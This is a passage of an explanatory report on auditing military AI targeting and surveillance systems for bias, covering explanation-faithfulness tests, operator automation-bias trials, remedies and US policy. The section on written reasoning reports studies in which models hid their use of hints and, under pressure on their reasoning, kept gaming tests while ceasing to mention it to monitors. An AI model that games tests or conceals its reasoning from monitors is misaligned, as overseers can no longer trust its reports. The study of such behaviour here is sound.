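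The maps need to be compared numerically as well as by eye. With a method called integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several of the model's layers had been scrambled, even though the correlation between the map's old and new values, with their signs included, had fallen to zero.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's result depends on the images used. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backprop passed too. It therefore makes sense to run the test on busy scenes like those the drone will film. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts the test to models that draw boxes around objects, as the drone classifier does.

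### Deleting what the heatmap highlights

A heatmap ranks the parts of an image by importance. The auditor can test the ranking by covering the parts in that order and recording the model's score at each step. For the man who scored 0.83, the auditor could cover a fifth of the image at a time, then repeat the test in many random orders and average the results for comparison.

| Share of image covered | Score, heatmap order | Score, random order |
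|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 60% | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Auditors usually summarize each curve by the area under it, which is smaller when the score falls sooner. To calculate the area, they average each pair of neighboring scores, multiply each average by 0.2 and add up the results. The area is 0.28 for the heatmap and 0.48 for the random order, so the heatmap found regions that mattered.

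A heatmap's score has to be compared with the score for random deletion. Lower is better. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), one model's heatmaps scored 0.544, slightly worse than random deletion at 0.508. Another model's heatmaps scored 0.221, much better than random deletion at 0.480. A supplier therefore can't rely on a good result from a different model.

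The main objection to this test, which also applies to counterfactuals, is that the score may fall because the edited image looks unnatural rather than because the covered area matters. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, demonstrated the problem on breast scans. When they covered areas in black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and random deletion 0.355, so the heatmaps seemed barely better than random. They then left the chosen areas out of the model's computation instead of blackening them, which is possible with transformers, a type of network that processes an image in patches. Grad-CAM now scored 0.336, against 0.512 for random deletion. The radar experiments suggest the same problem. Removing the background cut accuracy to 33 percent, but in a separate study that swapped in other backgrounds, accuracy fell only to between 50 and 60 percent.

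In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 explanation methods and found that their ranking depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. Replacements that removed more information also made the images less realistic. A supplier could choose the replacement that makes its own method look best, so the auditor should name at least two before the test and report the results for each. Staged footage is better because a volunteer can walk past the camera with a shovel and then again without it, so no pixels need replacing.

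Crowds also make explanations harder to check. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) shows a case in which the score for "person" stayed high after one person had been largely covered, because the model was still detecting another person in the image. Counting only detections in the original position solves this problem.

For Shapley values, the auditor can compare the drop in score that each value predicts with the actual drop. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a measure called infidelity:

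infidelity = average of (predicted change in score − actual change in score)²

In the earlier example, the man's Shapley values predict a drop of 0.34 without the long object, 0.20 without the dusk light and 0.19 without the group. The actual drops are 0.43, 0.30 and 0.23, which gives an infidelity of about 0.007, or a typical error of 0.08. But if the auditor removes all three features at once, the predicted and actual drops are both 0.73 and the error is zero. The auditor therefore has to test the changes that users will ask about, and analysts usually ask about one change at a time.

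### Planting a shortcut

Nobody knows for certain why an ordinary model produced its output, so an auditor has no known correct explanation to compare with. The auditor can instead have the developer train a copy of the model with a deliberate flaw. For example, the developer could add a small white square to the corner of every training image that shows a fighter. The auditor then adds the square to images of 100 civilians whom the copy had not marked as fighters. If the copy now marks 90 of them as fighters, it relies on the square, and a faithful explanation has to show this.

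Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted features in X-rays and photographs of dogs to test whether heatmaps would reveal that a model relied on them. In one experiment, the planted feature was a hospital's tag, added to the hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a model as flawed only if adding the planted feature changed its answer in more than 85 percent of cases. On X-rays with the tag, the flawed model's heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical. But the heatmaps of a normal model that ignored the tag scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag could be a false alarm. When the planted feature was a blurred background, the heatmaps didn't reliably reveal it.

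Dusk, like blur, affects the whole image, so a heatmap has no single place to highlight for it. The auditor would do better to brighten the image and measure the drone classifier's score again.

The same researchers asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People conclusively rejected the flawed models only when they had been warned about possible shortcuts and used a type of explanation that tests named concepts. Their median rating in that case was 2. The list of possible harms can supply such warnings because it names the features to test.

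Some later results are more encouraging. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unsuspected shortcuts. In *Learn to Rank* (2026), researchers added a white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses. Their method's first heatmap missed the circle, but the heatmap moved toward it as they refined the map using the flawed model. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), as more training images contained a planted patch, a larger share of the most important pixels fell inside it. Both shortcuts were small, visible shapes, so neither result shows that these methods would find shortcuts such as dusk or a herder's way of walking.

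### Repeating the explanation after small changes

*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) notes that heatmaps can change after small alterations to an image. An auditor can test for this by generating heatmaps for 20 nearly identical video frames, or for copies of one frame with slightly different brightness and compression. Suppose the man's score stays between 0.81 and 0.85, but the hottest area is the object on his shoulder in 12 frames, his basket in 5 and the ground in 3. The explanation the analyst sees would then depend on when the video was paused.

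If the score changes along with the heatmap, the explanation may be faithful and the model unstable. A stable heatmap is not evidence of faithfulness, because an edge detector would easily pass this test. The auditor therefore also needs the scrambling test.

### Whether written reasoning admits what mattered

When a language model writes out its reasoning, researchers can add a hint to a question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet this way, using questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the model changed its answer to match the hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

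The test counts only cases in which the answer switches to the hinted one, and a second language model usually judges whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because a short text has to leave some things out and the steps it includes may still have influenced the answer. This is a fair defense of the reasoning as a partial account, but it doesn't help an auditor looking for bias, because the omitted factor may be the source of the bias.

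Later findings are mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training, though that study tested only one kind of hint. The paper also cites a study which found that written reasoning is often unfaithful even when nobody has planted a hint.

A model's written reasoning can expose misconduct even when it is incomplete. In OpenAI research from 2025, also described by Naru News, a monitor that saw only a model's actions detected 60 percent of one kind of cheating on tests, while a monitor that also read the reasoning detected 95 percent. But when the researchers penalized a model for what it wrote in its reasoning, it continued some of the cheating and stopped mentioning it there.

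Google reported a similar effect in October 2026. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon. The passage analyzes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts, meaning ways to earn a good grade without doing the task properly, fell by 61 percent, as measured by related terms in the reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

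Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions also rose by 26 percent. If these signs tracked the actual number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126, and the number the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46. This was a small run that did not feed into any production model. But in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions. An auditor should ask the supplier of a planning tool whether anyone penalized or rewarded the content of its reasoning during training.

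In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning, partly because they can do more without writing it down. This forecast rests on two indirect measures, which Pachocki describes as imperfect. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, found that training can help. Rewarding models for reasoning that was informative about their outputs made the reasoning easier to monitor in all three models whose reasoning had previously been degraded.

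### Looking inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to find the internal signals that produce a model's output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires such an explanation to predict new cases and to survive tests that intervene in the model. The model may not use a signal that rises at dusk, so the auditor has to switch the signal off, or replace its dusk value with its value from a noon image, and see whether the "fighter" score falls.

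A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders address this by converting the model's internal activity into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies them to an aircraft classifier and warns that a feature may respond to a set of similar-looking images without affecting the model's answers.

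In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate a model's internal activity into words at each step of its written reasoning. They then train a classifier on these descriptions to detect where the reasoning stops reflecting what the model did. Such a tool could flag a suspicious recommendation, but it would also need to be tested for errors.

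No public study appears to have applied these internal methods to a fielded military image or planning model. The closest work uses research datasets. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about radar images of military vehicles, so analysts may soon receive written explanations of images as well. To use these internal methods, outside auditors would need access to a model's internals, which suppliers may refuse.

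### How a faithful explanation can hide bias

An explanation can report exactly what drove the output and still conceal bias, if it names a neutral feature that stands in for ethnicity. In the earlier phone example, a prepaid phone, weekly calls abroad and a home near workers' hostels together identified an ethnic minority almost perfectly. Suppose a model scores one migrant worker at 0.80, with these Shapley values:

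| Part of the score | Amount |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 0.10 |
| Contact with a known fighter | 0.20 |
| Weekly calls abroad | 0.18 |
| Home near the hostels | 0.17 |
| Prepaid phone | 0.15 |

A screen that displays only the main reason will show "contact with a known fighter", which sounds like a legitimate ground for suspicion. But the three features that reveal ethnicity together add 0.50 to the score, more than twice what the contact adds. The auditor should add up the values of features that point to the same group, then change those features together and see how far the score falls. It also helps to count how many civilians in each group have all the features that the explanations often cite.

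In images, the stand-in may be a cloak or a way of walking that nobody has listed. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, look for such cases by comparing heatmaps from three models. For the drone classifier, these would be:

1. the classifier itself
2. a model trained to predict whether somebody is a herder
3. a reference model trained to find fighters in footage with balanced numbers of herders and townspeople.

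The auditor divides each heatmap into a grid and ranks the squares by heat. The auditor then subtracts from the other two rankings whatever the reference model's ranking can predict, and calculates the correlation between the remainders. A high correlation means that the heatmaps of the classifier and the model that recognizes herders highlight the same places more than the task requires.

Achara and colleagues tested this on five datasets, including faces and chest X-rays, but not on military images. They found groups of images with different shortcut patterns and error rates, which a single average heatmap would have hidden. The method needs images with known group membership and heatmaps that accurately show what the model used. Two models can also use the same part of an image for different reasons. For example, both may use the area around a man's shoulder, one to detect a herder's stick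 and the other to detect a rifle.

For planning tools, an auditor can combine the hint test with the paired prompts described earlier, in which changing a community's name altered 40 of 200 recommendations. If the written reasoning mentions the community in only 8 of those 40 cases, a legal adviser reading the other 32 cannot tell from the reasoning that the name affected the recommendation. The auditor should rerun the prompts and count only the pairs that still differ.

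### What a pass or a failure allows an auditor to conclude

| Test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled model | The explanation depends on the model in some way | Reject the method for this model |
| Deletion | The highlighted areas affected the score more than random ones | Check whether the edits caused the result, and otherwise withhold the heatmap from users |
| Planted shortcut | The method can find shortcuts of that kind | Do not treat a clean explanation as evidence that such shortcuts are absent |
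| Small changes | The explanation does not depend on accidental details of the image | Find out whether the model or the method is unstable |
| Inserted hint | The reasoning usually mentions that kind of influence | Do not treat silence about a factor as evidence that it had no effect |

Passing this check applies only to the model version, explanation method and kinds of input that the auditor tested. Even if the explanations pass in all of a few dozen cases, the true failure rate could still be several percent.

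An explanation that passes every test may still describe a biased model. For example, it may faithfully show that dusk raises the scores the classifier gives herders, which is a serious fault in the classifier. A failed test doesn't show that the model is biased or inaccurate. The error rates for each group remain valid, but the auditor can't use the explanation to account for them, and an analyst can't use it as a reason to accept a red box.

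## Testing operators and software together

An audit has to test operators along with the software, because people can use a fair model unfairly. Suppose developers retrain the drone classifier until it wrongly puts red boxes on 2 in every 100 civilians, among both townspeople and herders. The analysts, who know more about town life than about herding, reject 65 percent of the wrong boxes on townspeople but only 40 percent of those on herders, whose sticks they mistake for rifles. They therefore pass on 0.7 in every 100 townspeople and 1.2 in every 100 herders to the commander. Herders are about 70 percent more likely to be wrongly passed on, even though the model's error rate is the same for both groups.

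Analysts can also correct a biased model. The classifier's earlier version wrongly marked 8 in 100 herders. Analysts who knew the hills well enough to reject three quarters of those mistaken marks would have cut the rate to 2 in 100.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead an analyst to act on a wrong output, such as a red box around a farmer, or planners to overlook someone the software didn't outline, such as a woman under an awning. The opposite failure, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from software.

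### How often cadets followed wrong advice

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers described its source as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

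Kahn and colleagues drew their comparison group from an earlier study, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia. They selected the 702 participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The earlier study found that over-reliance on AI varied with experience in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident.

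In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent, counting the many trials in which the AI was right. For only the trials in which it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Across all rounds, cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 percent), while the public changed theirs about equally often for both (11.7 against 11.4 percent).

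These results suggest that military training can reduce automation bias, but they don't prove it. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent, barely better than guessing. People who can do a task themselves have less reason to follow advice. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public also took the test three years before the cadets did, when fewer people had used AI tools.

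The cadets also gave their own answer before seeing the advice. An analyst normally sees the red box first, which probably makes an independent judgment harder. The experiment did not test explanations, errors of omission or the recognition of civilians, so an auditor can't use its 8.3 percent figure as an estimate for drone analysts.

### Distrust of good advice

Rejecting a correct output can be as deadly as accepting a wrong one. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

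Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4 percent of trials compared with 45.1 percent. Both figures probably overstate distrust. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, close to the roughly 524 easier rounds in which they had AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of 9 conditions). It therefore seems to include cadets whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. An auditor should count a rejection only when the person's first answer differed from the advice.

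The most dangerous form of distrust in the drone classifier would be ignoring its gray outlines. An analyst who has seen many shadows outlined as people may start to dismiss the outlines, including those around real civilians. Analysts might also dismiss outlines around young men more readily than those around women, so the auditor has to count these rejections by group too. Kahn and colleagues conclude that reducing over-reliance does not automatically reduce distrust. Training that only warns analysts about the software's mistakes could therefore make them reject more of its correct outputs.

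### When explanations help and when they mislead

Most of the evidence on explanations comes from civilian tasks, and much of it is discouraging. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept AI advice, but their decisions were no more accurate. In the other, by Zhang and colleagues, people used AI to predict incomes. Explanations had no significant effect on their trust and could make the decisions they reached with the AI less accurate.

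A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make people examine an output critically and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or take too much effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. DARPA's explainable AI program, described earlier, had more positive results when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual.

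These findings may differ because users could check some explanations but not others. A heatmap that highlights a man's shoulder can prompt an analyst to zoom in and see a shovel. If the analyst has no time to zoom in, the same heatmap may look like confirmation that the man is carrying a weapon. The explanation "contact with a known fighter" is riskier still if the analyst cannot open the phone record behind it, because it makes an untested score sound justified.

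### Showing people a model's ethnic bias

An explanation can also warn users that a model is biased. Daish and colleagues tested this with 48 Americans recruited online, half Black and half white. The participants read prisoners' profiles and decided whether to grant parole. Each made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart showing how strongly the AI was biased and against which ethnic group. The researchers made up the recommendations so that half were right, and generated the charts at random.

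The main result is the gap between how often each participant denied parole to Black and to white prisoners who did not go on to reoffend. This gap averaged 39.6 percentage points without AI, 19.8 with AI and 17.0 with the charts. Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer.

Much of this decline may be due to the unequal numbers of decisions. Working alone, each participant judged only two Black and two white prisoners who did not reoffend. With so few prisoners, someone who decided by tossing a coin would show an average gap of about 38 points. The gap would be 27 points with four prisoners from each group, as in the AI condition, and 20 points with eight, as in the chart condition. Daish and colleagues say that they ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant effect of the unequal numbers, but coin tosses alone reproduce most of the reported decline.

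The other results give little reason to expect a large benefit. Participants were right about 60 percent of the time in all three conditions. They agreed with the AI in 59 percent of cases without the charts and 57 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also found the system with charts harder to use, and only 60 percent of their answers correctly identified the group the AI was biased against.

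Little of this applies to a drone crew, because the participants were not experts and the AI's advice was worthless by design, whereas an analyst's software is usually right. But the idea deserves a military trial, in which a display could tell analysts that the software wrongly marks herders as fighters four times as often as townspeople, if the audit has found this. The trial would also have to check whether analysts then overcorrect by rejecting red boxes on herders who are fighters.

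### How many minutes each target gets

Before running a trial, the auditor needs to know how much time reviewers will have for each target in the field. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day and the force has 20 reviewers, each working a 12-hour shift. That gives them 14,400 minutes in total, or 14.4 minutes per target if they do nothing else. The table also shows the time per target if a third of each shift goes to breaks, handovers and other duties, and if two people have to review every target.

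| Proposed targets a day | Whole shift spent on review | A third of the shift spent on other duties | Other duties and two reviewers per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| 5,000 | 2.9 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 58 seconds |

At 5,000 targets, the force would need 100 reviewers to restore the original 14.4 minutes per target. If it takes ten minutes to check a target against a second source, 20 reviewers who also have other duties can check 960 targets a day, which is nearly all of 1,000 but less than a fifth of 5,000. Reviewers also have less time per target than the average during busy periods. If 500 targets arrive within two hours, ten reviewers on duty have 2.4 minutes for each.

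The lower number of targets is realistic. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that the United States hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its strikes on Iran. The higher number matches the daily capacity reported for Maven after the military added language models. The number of reviewers, 20, is an assumption based on the size of the targeting cell in the US exercises described earlier. Even 58 seconds is longer than the 20-second reviews reported for Lavender, although Kahn and colleagues think that reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

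*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) warns that when software generates very long target lists, people under time pressure may skip verification entirely. The auditor should therefore base the trial's time limits on the busiest period the force plans for, and count the boxes nobody opened as well as those somebody approved too quickly.

### Setting up the trial

The participants should be the analysts who will use the software, with the training, screens and written procedures they will have in the field. The procedures matter because they can cause over-reliance by themselves. If they require analysts to accept every box that scores above 0.9, a wrong acceptance is the fault of whoever wrote them. Developers make poor participants because they know where the software tends to fail.

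Next, the auditor collects clips in which independent evidence shows who each person is, such as staged footage with volunteers. Some clips contain mistakes the software actually made, chosen to cover the groups on the list of possible harms. These errors should not be much more common than in real use. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people over-rely more on consistently accurate automation than on automation whose accuracy varies. If half the boxes in a trial were wrong, the analysts would soon become suspicious and catch more errors than they would at work.

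For the drone classifier, suppose 80 percent of red boxes are right in practice. Each session then has 50 clips, of which 40 show fighters, 5 show townspeople and 5 show herders. The analysts see the person in one of three ways:

- with a plain white pointer and no label or score, so that they judge alone
- with the red box and score
- with the red box, the score and a heatmap.

Each analyst does each version twice, once with ten minutes per clip and once with two, for a total of six sessions and about 30 hours of work. The auditor varies the session order between analysts and rotates the clips so that practice or an easy set of clips doesn't favor one display. Every session has the same number of decisions, which avoids the problem in the parole experiment. With 40 analysts, each combination of display and time limit produces 200 judgments about each civilian group.

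Auditors need a separate task to test whether planners notice civilians the software has missed. Planners look at a market scene with 20 people, 15 of whom the software has outlined, and estimate how many civilians are there. Dorsey describes the risk of anchoring, in which a first number pulls later judgments toward it. To measure this effect, the auditor can have half of the planners write down their own count before they see the outlines, then compare the two groups' estimates.

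### Reading the results by group

The results might look like this:

| Display | Time per clip | Wrong boxes accepted, townspeople | Wrong boxes accepted, herders | Fighters wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White pointer | 10 minutes | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| Red box | 10 minutes | 25% | 40% | 6% |
| Red box and heatmap | 10 minutes | 20% | 25% | 8% |
| White pointer | 2 minutes | 30% | 35% | 20% |
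| Red box | 2 minutes | 35% | 60% | 5% |
| Red box and heatmap | 2 minutes | 40% | 70% | 4% |

For the white pointer, "accepted" means analysts called the civilian a fighter without any advice. The difference between the pointer and the red box therefore measures automation bias. With two minutes per clip, the box raises wrong acceptances by 5 percentage points for townspeople and by 25 points for herders. It also reduces the share of fighters that analysts reject from 20 to 5 percent. Analysts had mostly become more willing to accept whatever the software marked, but an auditor who looked only at the last figure would think the software had improved their judgment.

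The heatmap helps when analysts have ten minutes but seems to do harm when they have two. The harm is less certain than the benefit. With two minutes, analysts made 140 wrong acceptances out of 200 with the heatmap and 120 out of 200 without it, a difference of 10 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 19. The true uncertainty is probably larger because each analyst made five of the 200 judgments. The auditor should repeat the two-minute part of the trial, and in the meantime the force should not show the heatmap to analysts working at that speed.

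Review times can help explain a gap between groups. If analysts spend 80 seconds on a wrong box around a townsperson but only 50 on one around a herder, they may be assuming that herders are guilty. If the times are equal, they may not know what a herder's stick looks like, and training could help.

These clips can't show whether the software is better than an analyst working alone, because the auditor chose them for the software's mistakes. That comparison needs a random sample of people, and a large one, since few civilians produce an error. With two minutes per clip, it might give these results:

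| Who decides | Townspeople wrongly marked, per 100 | Herders wrongly marked, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Software alone | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Analysts reviewing the software's marks | 0.7 | 1.2 |

If herders make up a tenth of the civilians, analysts and software together wrongly mark 0.75% of civilians, a lower rate than either has alone. But herders were less likely to be wrongly marked before the force introduced the software.

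Analysts who know they are being tested are likely to be more careful than usual, so the results are probably optimistic. Their skills may also decline with use of the software. Dorsey warns that commanders who repeatedly follow recommendations may lose the ability to judge for themselves. Repeating the sessions with the white pointer after six months of use would show whether analysts have become worse at working without the software.

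### Whether approval amounts to control

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, gave the usual official assurance in a March 2026 video quoted by DefenseScoop: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Klare says officers supposedly review every target before a strike, but warns of a growing danger that they will rely too much on the system.

The same issue came up at a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, including experts from Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

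Cooper and the witnesses could both be right, because Cooper's statement is about who decides and the witnesses were concerned with whether that decision amounts to control. If analysts with two minutes per clip accept 60 percent of the wrong boxes on herders, a person has still made every final decision, but the witnesses could still question whether the analysts were in control.

A British parliamentary committee reached a similar view about automated decisions in civilian life. According to Crick (2026) in *Human rights in the loop*, the committee argued that a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach a view that the system has not simply shaped. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs the authority and practical power to act on that view in the time available. An auditor can test this in a trial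 by having a commander press for more targets, then counting how many correct rejections the analysts withdraw.

US lawmakers have proposed rules that would affect such trials. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. This would help against automation bias only if reviewers have time to consult the other source. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reviews six Senate bills and finds that none fully defines meaningful human control or specifies how training should deal with automation bias. Senator Adam Schiff's bill comes closest to requiring a trial like this one, since it calls for tests that include a realistic civilian presence and assess how people and machines interact.

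Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require evidence that AI-enabled systems for using force have error rates no higher than those of trained human operators. The result of such a test depends on what the force counts as the system and which civilians it includes in the average. In the example, the software alone would fail, with 2 errors per 100 civilians against the analysts' 1. The software and its reviewers together would pass on average, with 0.75 errors per 100, but fail for herders, with 1.2.

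## Deciding whether to field the system and with what limits

Once the tests of the software and its users are complete, an official can approve the system, approve it with limits on its use, send it back or reject it. Full approval makes sense only if the upper end of every group's confidence interval is below the limit set in advance and the operators have passed their own trial. If an interval contains that limit, as group B's did earlier, the official should send the system back for a larger test of that group.

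Approving the system with limits makes sense when a unit can recognize and avoid the conditions in which it fails, such as dusk. A rule against using the software on herders would not work in a market where they mix with townspeople. Rejecting the system is right if nobody can link a feature in the target profile to military status or conduct, if the remedies have failed, or if the supplier refuses access the auditor needs.

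The person who signs the approval should not be the one who promised a delivery date. The approval should name the software version, the threshold, the area and the groups tested. It should also expire, for example after six months, because otherwise a unit may still be relying on it long after the population or the software has changed.

### What each remedy costs

Suppose the auditor tests the drone classifier in the hills on 1,000 herders and 100 fighters. It wrongly marks 80 herders, far above the limit of 3 in 100, and misses 20 fighters. The force could try five remedies, with results like these:

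| Remedy | Herders wrongly marked | Upper end of the interval | Fighters missed | Delay or effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 9.8% | 20 | None |
| Retrain, giving existing herder footage more weight | 60 | 7.6% | 24 | Three weeks |
| Raise the threshold in the hills | 30 | 4.3% | 45 | Two days |
| Film more herders and retrain | 18 | 2.8% | 18 | Four months |
| Require a second source for every mark | 16 | 2.6% | 30 | Ten minutes per mark |
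| Turn off red boxes in the hills | 0 | No marks to test | 100 | None |

The higher threshold brings the measured rate down to exactly 3 percent, but the true rate could still be above 4, so the classifier fails. The higher threshold also more than doubles the number of missed fighters. The force can apply it to a whole area, though, so the software does not have to infer who is a herder. Raising the threshold would not reduce the number of missed civilians, which depends on the separate threshold for detecting people.

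New footage gives the best balance in this example, but nobody can know that in advance. The force might spend four months filming and labeling, and put more local people under surveillance, then find that the camera was the problem. Retraining can also change the results for townspeople, so the auditor must retest every group.

The second source clears 64 of the 80 marked herders and confirms 70 of the 80 marked fighters. At ten minutes each, the 160 checks take about 27 hours. This remedy depends on the two sources making different mistakes. Another analyst watching the same video may mistake the same stick for a rifle, but someone who knows the village probably won't. SIPRI recommends several layers of verification for decision support, but leaves open whether users in a fast operation can also be expected to spot bias.

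Turning off the red boxes protects herders from the software's mistakes but not from the analysts' own. The figure of 100 missed fighters overstates what the force loses by turning them off, because analysts can still find some of those fighters without the software. The fair comparison for every remedy is with what the force would achieve using its present methods. The limit is more reliable if the software turns off the boxes automatically at a boundary on the map than if a tired crew has to follow a written instruction to ignore them.

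In this case, the force could approve the classifier for use in the hills but require a second source, and film more herders in the meantime to retrain it. If the retrained version passes, the official can drop the extra check. If the unit can't spare the 27 hours, the red boxes should stay off in the hills.

### Limits on what autonomous weapons may attack, and where

An autonomous weapon can't wait ten minutes for a second source, so its limits have to be set before launch. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted favored using such weapons only against objects that are military by nature and only outside populated areas.

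The first limit allows attacks on tanks but not on houses used as command posts, which software can identify only by interpreting people's behavior. It also excludes objects that are military because of their location, such as a mountain pass, or their purpose, such as a hotel that an army plans to turn into barracks. The hotel's appearance does not reveal those plans. The limit rules out attacks on people too, so the software does not have to classify a man with a rifle as a hunter or a fighter, or a gesture as surrender.

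Keeping the weapon out of populated areas avoids the changing surroundings where representative data is hardest to collect. It also leaves fewer civilians for the weapon to misidentify or fail to detect.

These limits reduce bias but don't eliminate it. One hypothetical case at SIPRI's workshop was a loitering munition that looked for weapons storage facilities, which are military by nature. Participants warned that if the software relied on layout and building materials, it could still misidentify buildings in a region whose architecture the developers had not studied. Even when the target is a tank, its crew may climb out to surrender. The auditor therefore still has to test the software on lookalikes, such as grain stores, and on scenes with people nearby.

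A force that accepts both limits gives up autonomous attacks on infantry and on anything in a town, where much of its fighting may take place. That is probably why many armed forces would resist them. The limits are expert proposals, and current law does not impose them as such.

### What binds the US armed forces

National policies that mention bias or auditing differ in legal force. A statute binds the whole defense department. Directives also bind staff, but the department's leaders can rewrite or waive them. Principles and strategies mostly describe aims.

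In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Equitable" means the department will take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. "Traceable" means staff should understand the technology well enough for their role, and methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. Neither principle sets an error limit or requires a test, so a program's managers could claim to follow both without comparing error rates between groups.

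The Department of Defense's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The 2023 version added ethical principles that new weapons programs must follow, though Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits. Typically, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this process for an urgent military need (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

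US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Defense Department's directive on these weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service says a person can meet this requirement by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously, though people often think the requirement means that someone approves each target. Yet a department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop. An auditor should ask exactly which decision the person makes.

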